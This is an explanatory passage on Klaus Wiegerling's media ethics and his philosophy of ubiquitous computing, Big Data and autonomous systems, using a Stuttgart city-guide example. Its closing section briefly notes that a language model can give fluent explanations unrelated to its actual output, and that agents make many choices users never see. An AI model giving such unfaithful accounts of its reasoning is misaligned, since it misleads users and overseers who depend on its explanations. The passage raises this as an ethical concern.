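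Many philosophers define privacy as control over what others learn about oneself. By that definition, a contestant who has signed a contract and knows where the cameras are has chosen to give up some privacy, and nobody has wronged her. On the submedial view, she has lost something whether or not she agreed to it, because everything she does is now material for an audience. This explains why an hour a day in a room without cameras would matter to her. It would matter less if she spent the hour planning how to look good on screen, so privacy in this sense seems to require freedom from the audience's attention as well as from the cameras.

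"Submedial" has to mean something like "beneath the media that bring things before a public". If it meant beneath all media, diaries and love letters would not count as private, because writing is a medium. Nothing in human life would count as private if media begin with the body, and Wiegerling later called the lived body the origin of mediality. Under the less literal meaning, the diary is private and the conclusion about the contestant does not change.

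Even with this correction, the concept fits broadcasting better than data processing. Hammwöhner and Wolff describe a man who takes part in an online self-help forum for people with multiple sclerosis or an addiction, and whom a health insurer then rejects without explanation. He published his remarks himself, so they were no longer submedial, and the harm came from their use for a purpose he had not expected. For Hammwöhner and Wolff, the danger is that others who know enough about a person to calculate his behaviour can influence him, and he can then no longer act independently or argue with them on equal terms. This account covers both the forum and the library's loan records, which no audience sees.

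Hammwöhner had earlier come closer to Wiegerling's position. He noted that the word "person" comes from the mask worn by ancient actors, and argued that people can be responsible agents only if they have boundaries behind which others may not look. This is a reason to protect a submedial area, although Hammwöhner allows that cultures draw its boundary in different places.

### Among German information and media ethicists

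Wiegerling was closest to Capurro. Hammwöhner and Wolff quote Capurro, who called information ethics a descriptive theory of the structures and power relations that govern how people deal with information in different cultures and periods. Both men thus began with description, but Capurro compared cultures, for example Japanese and Western ideas of privacy, while Wiegerling was mainly interested in how a medium affects its users. They also co-wrote a chapter on ethics for information specialists, published in 1999.

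The information scientist Rainer Kuhlen defined information ethics as the ethics of electronic spaces in which people deal with knowledge and information. He based it on discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is justified if everyone affected could accept its consequences in a fair discussion. He and Capurro largely agreed on the problems, including data protection, free access to information and the digital divide, but Kuhlen wanted a method for resolving them. Hammwöhner considers Kuhlen's approach circular, because a discussion is only fair if all participants can obtain the relevant information, so Kuhlen has to assume rights to information before he can justify them.

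Wiegerling reviewed Kuhlen's *Informationsethik* in the journal *Publizistik* in March 2005. He also taught the work of Karl-Otto Apel, a founder of discourse ethics, at three universities between 2007 and 2013. His interest in ethics therefore extended beyond the 1998 textbook, which stressed description.

There is little evidence of how the textbook was received, and no review has come to light. Hammwöhner, writing both alone and with Wolff, cites its opening pages for the definition of media ethics and its relation to information ethics. *Medienethik*, a text from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), lists it among ten basic works. The list also includes a handbook from 2010, so the agency was still recommending Wiegerling's book at least twelve years after it came out. Capurro listed the 1995 reader among his relevant publications in a 2004 overview of information ethics.

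The only courses known to draw on this work are Wiegerling's own, and it is not known whether other lecturers assigned the textbook. He also wrote for a journal on the teaching of philosophy and ethics in 2006.

Wiegerling lists a Korean translation with an additional introduction (Seoul, 2004) and a Russian translation (Moscow, from 2003), but his list is the only known evidence for either. In 2013 he expected a Serbo-Croatian translation of a revised version and a Portuguese collection of nine essays, published in Porto Alegre, to appear in 2014. It is not known whether they did. According to the same list, the 2008 chapter was published in Serbo-Croatian in a philosophical yearbook in Banja Luka.

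## Intelligent environments, Big Data and autonomous systems

In his 1998 textbook, Wiegerling asked how a medium influences human behaviour. The question is harder to answer when people do not notice the medium. He worked on such a case in Nexus, a research centre officially called SFB 627, which opened at the University of Stuttgart in January 2003. More than thirty scientists in nine groups took part, with funding for an initial four years, according to slides from the university. They wanted to combine readings from billions of sensors with the web and digital libraries, so that any program could use a model of its user's surroundings. The researchers expected most applications to use such information in the near future, according to *Nexus*, a short project description from the University of Stuttgart.

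In 2005 Wiegerling wrote the report *Leben in einer vernetzten und informatisierten Welt* ("Life in a Networked and Computerised World") for the centre with Jessica Heesen, the Stuttgart philosopher of technology Christoph Hubig, and Oliver Siemoneit. According to its title, Wiegerling's own twenty-page chapter moves from the problem of context to the question of user stereotypes.

### A guide through the city

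The engineers had in mind applications such as a city guide. If a man on a day trip to Stuttgart stands outside a church for ten minutes at midday, the guide on his phone has to infer what he would like to see next.

In *Ubiquitous Computing*, Hubig (2007) refers to the joint report when he explains how such systems work. The guide first combines its sensor readings, such as the man's position, his walking speed and the time, into a model of his situation. The model contains only what sensors can register, so it leaves out that his parents married in this church or that he is waiting for a friend who is late.

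The guide then adds information from the internet and classifies the situation, perhaps as sightseeing. To do this, it needs an ontology, which in computer science is a formal scheme of the things in a domain and their relations. In the title of a 2008 conference paper on ontologies, Wiegerling named "cultural specification" and "temporalization" as two basic problems. For instance, a tourist sees a church as a monument, while a parishioner sees it as a place of prayer, and on Sunday morning the tourist may have to stay outside. In *Ethical Challenges of Ubiquitous Computing*, the introduction to issue 8 of the *International Review of Information Ethics*, Phillips and Wiegerling (2007) warn that systems may reduce situations to typical moments and lose what is ambiguous in them, for example that the man may be praying and admiring the tower at the same time.

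Next the guide has to classify the man as a type of visitor. According to Hubig, developers can define user types in advance, such as the older tourist who likes architecture, and assign preferences to each. Or the system can learn routines from the man's repeated behaviour. The guide therefore holds him either to other people's tastes or to his own past ones. It seems to treat him as an individual, but it does so by fitting him to a pattern. Wiegerling named this conflict in the subtitle of a 2007 lecture on identity, "individualisation versus typologisation".

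Finally, the guide suggests a walk to three more churches. If he follows it because he sees no other suggestion, the guide may record a success and show him even more churches. Johnny Hartz Søraker and Philip Brey, writing in Phillips and Wiegerling's issue, trace such problems to the behaviourist assumption that a system can infer what people want from what they visibly do. They list "reciprocal adaptation" among the resulting difficulties, along with differences in behaviour between cultures and the user's inability to configure the system by hand.

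A human guide would also guess from a few clues and might mistake the man for a lover of churches. But he would see that she was guessing and could tell her she was wrong. A stereotype does much less damage if the person can correct it, so the interface between user and system matters a lot.

### The loss of the interface

At a ticket machine, a traveller knows when he is giving a command, because he presses a button. Søraker and Brey point out that people can easily tell such actions from the rest of what they do. In an intelligent environment, walking, pausing and looking can all count as input. Wiegerling (2007), in *Das Grundproblem des UbiComp und das Stuttgarter Konzept der Parallelkommunikation*, sees the basic problem of ubiquitous systems in the disappearance of the interface and the loss of experiences of resistance. He returned to it in an English paper of 2008, whose title names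 "two basic questions of ethics" alongside "the loss of the interface in ambient intelligence". ("Ambient intelligence" is a near-synonym for ubiquitous computing that stresses adaptation to the user.)

By standing still, the visitor prompted the guide to plan his afternoon, and he may not notice that he asked for anything. People have long delegated tasks to devices, but they usually knew they were doing it. According to Hubig, ubiquitous systems also do the delegating for them.

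He also finds it hard to check the advice he gets, because it looks the same on his phone whatever the reason behind it. If the guide steers him away from a certain street, the advice may be based on his habits or on an inferred gap in his plans. The city may want to spread out the crowds, an operator may need to recover the cost of some equipment, or the data may be incomplete. Hubig lists reasons of all these kinds.

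Refusing is difficult too. The man can only turn down routes that the guide shows him, and if he switches it off, others can draw conclusions from the gap in the data.

The two questions that Wiegerling still treated as fundamental ten years later are probably those in the 2008 title: who is acting, and what counts as reality in surroundings shaped by media. In *The question of ethics in ambient intelligence*, Wiegerling (2015) adds that a person can be responsible only if he is aware of the sphere in which he acts and has a choice. Suppose the guide leads the man across a private garden that its map shows as a path. Ordinary ethics would excuse him because he did not know the garden was private. Wiegerling's broader concern is a world in which people are regularly in this position.

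Wiegerling's account of reality explains why he cares so much about resistance. In German, *Wirklichkeit* (reality) is related to *wirken*, to have an effect. For Wiegerling, resistance to our will guarantees reality, together with the wider horizon in which things are connected. He does not equate reality with the concrete thing in front of us, because perception can always misjudge that thing, as when we mistake a film set for a house. The resistance can be "hyletic" (from the Greek word for matter), like a locked door; social, like a friend who says no; or ideal, like a calculation that does not work out.

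A system that anticipates wishes removes only some of this resistance. The guide's users still face Stuttgart's hills, as well as the guide's own mistakes. Phillips and Wiegerling themselves write that ubiquity will never be total and that such systems will work only in "pockets". Wiegerling also holds that people need resistance to form a personal identity. That is plausible for a child who is never told no. How much resistance an adult needs, and whether a city guide removes any that matters, are psychological questions that can't be settled by defining reality.

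### Parallel communication

The remedy proposed in Stuttgart was "parallel communication", a separate channel in which people can discuss what a system is doing on their behalf. In Hubig's version, they negotiate about the processes they have delegated. These discussions can take place between users and the system, between users and developers, or in society at large. The man could open a suggestion and see that the guide has classified him as an architecture enthusiast. Users could complain to the developers that poorer districts never appear, and the city council could debate whether the guide may redirect crowds.

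None of this works unless people notice that there is something to discuss. Hubig therefore calls showing the medium's traces the first commandment of media ethics.

Phillips and Wiegerling concede that too much openness would defeat the purpose of the technology. A guide that justified every turn would be more tiring than a paper map, and at some point the user has to trust it. In the same issue, Heesen and Siemoneit look to political debate about privacy and autonomy to create that trust, much as passengers rely on inspectors to test the brakes of a bus. But an inspector can test brakes without knowing anyone on board, while the user usually has to find out for himself whether the guide has misjudged him, so public oversight cannot replace his own channel.

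### Intelligent worlds and equipped bodies

The title of *Philosophie intelligenter Welten* (2011) began as the subtitle of "From Ubiquitous Computing to Virtualisation: On the Philosophy of Intelligent Worlds", an essay published in Banja Luka in 2008 by the same four people who wrote the Nexus report. Wiegerling's shorter pieces from those years suggest the book's main theses. The title of a 2010 contribution states that the world can literally undergo *Entgegenständlichung* in the intelligent environment. A *Gegenstand* is an object, literally something that stands against us, so *Entgegenständlichung* means that things stop standing in our way and thereby stop being objects for us. This extends the argument about resistance from single devices to the world as a whole.

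A 2012 essay examines how the relation between the lived body and the lifeworld changes in intelligent environments. Husserl's lifeworld comes before any scientific description, whereas an intelligent environment works only because engineers have already described the people in it. Someone who takes a city guided by such systems for granted is therefore also taking the engineers' model of its residents for granted. The difference is a matter of degree, since a house with electric light also depends on physics, but its wiring can be designed without a theory of who lives there.

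Wiegerling called ubiquitous computing a "concrete utopia" in 2008. He did not forecast a fully intelligent world, and he and Phillips described the extreme version as a fantasy in which the technology takes over God's attributes and becomes all-knowing and present everywhere.

Wiegerling also wrote essays on technology and the body. "Der überflüssige Leib" ("The Superfluous Lived Body", 2002), on the utopias of information technology, appeared in seven languages in the theological journal *Concilium*. Later titles refer to "digital" lived bodies, the technically "upgraded" human being and "secondary" *Leiblichkeit* (embodiment).

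The example of a woman with diabetes shows what the term may mean. She used to recognise low blood sugar by trembling and sweating. Now a sensor under her skin sets off an alarm before she feels anything, and after a year she may say that she "feels low" when she has in fact read a number. She still experiences her body from within, but a measurement has become part of the experience. The alarm may save her life at night, but it may also lead her to distrust what she feels, which is a problem if the sensor fails.

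Two of the essays connect this kind of equipment with a change in what people mean by health. If being healthy means having readings within a range, a person can be ill without symptoms. Doctors have diagnosed high blood pressure that way for a century, so the idea is older than implants. Continuous measurement is newer, as are devices that act on the result, for example by releasing insulin.

### Big Data and datafication

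At ITAS, Wiegerling applied these questions to datafication, the conversion of more and more of life into data that machines can process. His main text on the subject is the chapter he wrote with Nerurkar and Wadephul for the ABIDA project's book. Hubig and Heesen belonged to the working group that discussed it, so members of the Stuttgart circle were still working together.

The chapter distinguishes ethical questions in the narrower sense, which concern values such as human dignity and autonomy, from metaethical questions. The latter concern the conditions for having an ethical discussion at all, including who the acting subject is and what counts as real. According to the summary in Kolany-Raiser and colleagues, the chapter also distinguishes ethics from law, since a statute need not express a moral claim.

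Wiegerling's introduction sets out several basic problems with Big Data. One is the belief that the quality of data hardly matters if there is enough of it. More data evens out random errors, but if a sensor reads too low for one group of patients, a million more readings will contain the same error. Another problem is putting correlations before the search for causes. He also calls similarity a cultural attribution. Two patients may share their age, weight and blood values while one lives with her family and the other alone on the fourth floor. Whether they are similar depends on which features are counted, and someone has to decide that no matter how much data there is.

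Wiegerling describes datafication as both "articulation" and "disarticulation". A doctor's note that a patient has slept badly since her husband died might become a figure for hours of sleep. The figure is precise enough for a program to compare with thousands of others, but it leaves out the connection to her husband's death. Wiegerling concludes that a data society falls short of a knowledge society, apparently because data become knowledge only when somebody understands what they are about.

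He also wrote the part on health care, where he finds a conflict between relief and incapacitation (*Entmündigung*, literally the removal of legal majority). A program that detects early signs of blood poisoning relieves a nurse on a busy ward. But if after some years nobody dares to overrule it, the system has taken over the staff's role in making judgements. Wiegerling expects such shifts of power and warns that patients lose their individuality when people forget that the technology is a tool. He also objects to putting the optimisation of existing arrangements ahead of judging them. For example, software may fill every bed efficiently without anyone asking whether the ward has enough nurses.

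Wadephul asks whether research will in future start from data instead of hypotheses. Nerurkar examines high-frequency trading and competing programs modelled on a perfectly rational economic agent. Wiegerling, Nerurkar and Wadephul say they want to identify ethical problems, not solve them. This aim fits poorly with ABIDA's task, which *Ethische Standards für Big Data und deren Begründung* (Selke, Biniok and colleagues, 2018) describes as developing options for politics, research and development. That report, written for the project and based partly on interviews with about sixty experts, has a long chapter of recommendations. Wiegerling's chapter is closer to his old view that media ethics should describe new problems, and a hospital manager would need something more to act on. The three men continued their collaboration in the 2020 volume *Datafizierung und Big Data*.

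### Autonomy in people and machines

Engineers call a machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, autonomous if it acts without step-by-step instructions. Wiegerling uses "autonomous systems" in this sense, but he expects much more of an autonomous person. The ABIDA chapter takes decision, meaning conscious and chosen action, as the central assumption of ethics. It places autonomy beside dignity and subsidiarity, the principle of helping people only with what they cannot do themselves. Under this principle, a care robot would open only the jars that a patient can't open herself.

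By this standard, present machines are autonomous only if they consciously choose, and Wiegerling implies that they do not when he insists that they are tools. He seems to grant them autonomy only in the engineers' sense, not the moral one. His definition would not rule out a conscious machine, although his view of the lived body may have given him further reasons for doubt.

"Autonomous systems have a capacity to incapacitate the user", Wiegerling wrote in 2015. A system can do this without having a mind. He worries that smart systems shape the world for people who can no longer control or guide how they do so.

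An obvious objection is that technology has always shaped experience. Roads determine where people walk, and clocks determine when they eat. Wiegerling can hardly deny this, since he traces mediality back to the lived body. The best reply from his circle is Hubig's example of a trodden path through rough country. The path also guides walkers and saves them from having to find a way, but they can see it and decide to leave it. Phillips and Wiegerling likewise argue that the more a system disappears, the harder people find it to confront or oppose.

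The difference depends on adaptation as well as invisibility, since sewers are invisible too and hardly anyone feels incapacitated by them. A path is the same for everyone, so two walkers can compare notes and discover that it avoids the village, but if a guide shows each visitor a different city, neither knows what the other saw. With adaptation included, the reply is good, though it applies only to technology that is both hidden and adaptive.

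### The predictions and present systems

Much of this argument is conceptual. What machines can do has no bearing on whether responsibility requires a choice or whether similarity depends on the features one selects. Other claims are predictions, and their record is mixed.

Computers have not vanished into the walls in the way Mark Weiser imagined when he introduced the idea of ubiquitous computing in 1991. By 2016 about 78 per cent of Germans aged fourteen or over had a smartphone, according to a survey cited by Kolany-Raiser and colleagues, and the phone often links household devices to the internet. People therefore look at an interface for much of the day. The data collection behind it has disappeared from view, since phones often pass personal data to companies without the user noticing. Wiegerling was largely right about the disappearance of the interface if he meant the place where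 people can see what they are handing over, but wrong if he meant the screen. The vocabulary also changed. In *Ethics for the Internet of Things*, Weil and Haarkötter (2014) presented their subject as the successor to that of the 2007 issue.

The prediction about stereotypes has held up less well. Current systems can draw on one person's long history instead of a handful of types. An assistant built on a large language model can also ask the man why he is standing outside the church and use his answer, for example that he is waiting for a friend. Ambiguity therefore no longer has to be lost, although the conceptual point still holds because the assistant's guesses rest on patterns in other people's data.

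Language models also make parallel communication much easier to build than it was in 2007, because users can ask in ordinary words why they got a suggestion. But a model can give a fluent reason that had little to do with its output, so being able to ask helps only if somebody can check the answers.

AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, only partly fit Wiegerling's fears. Someone who tells an agent to book a weekend in Stuttgart delegates the job explicitly, a step Hubig thought ubiquitous systems would make unnecessary. But the traveller consciously chooses only the weekend, while the agent makes dozens of smaller choices about trains, hotels and prices that he never sees.
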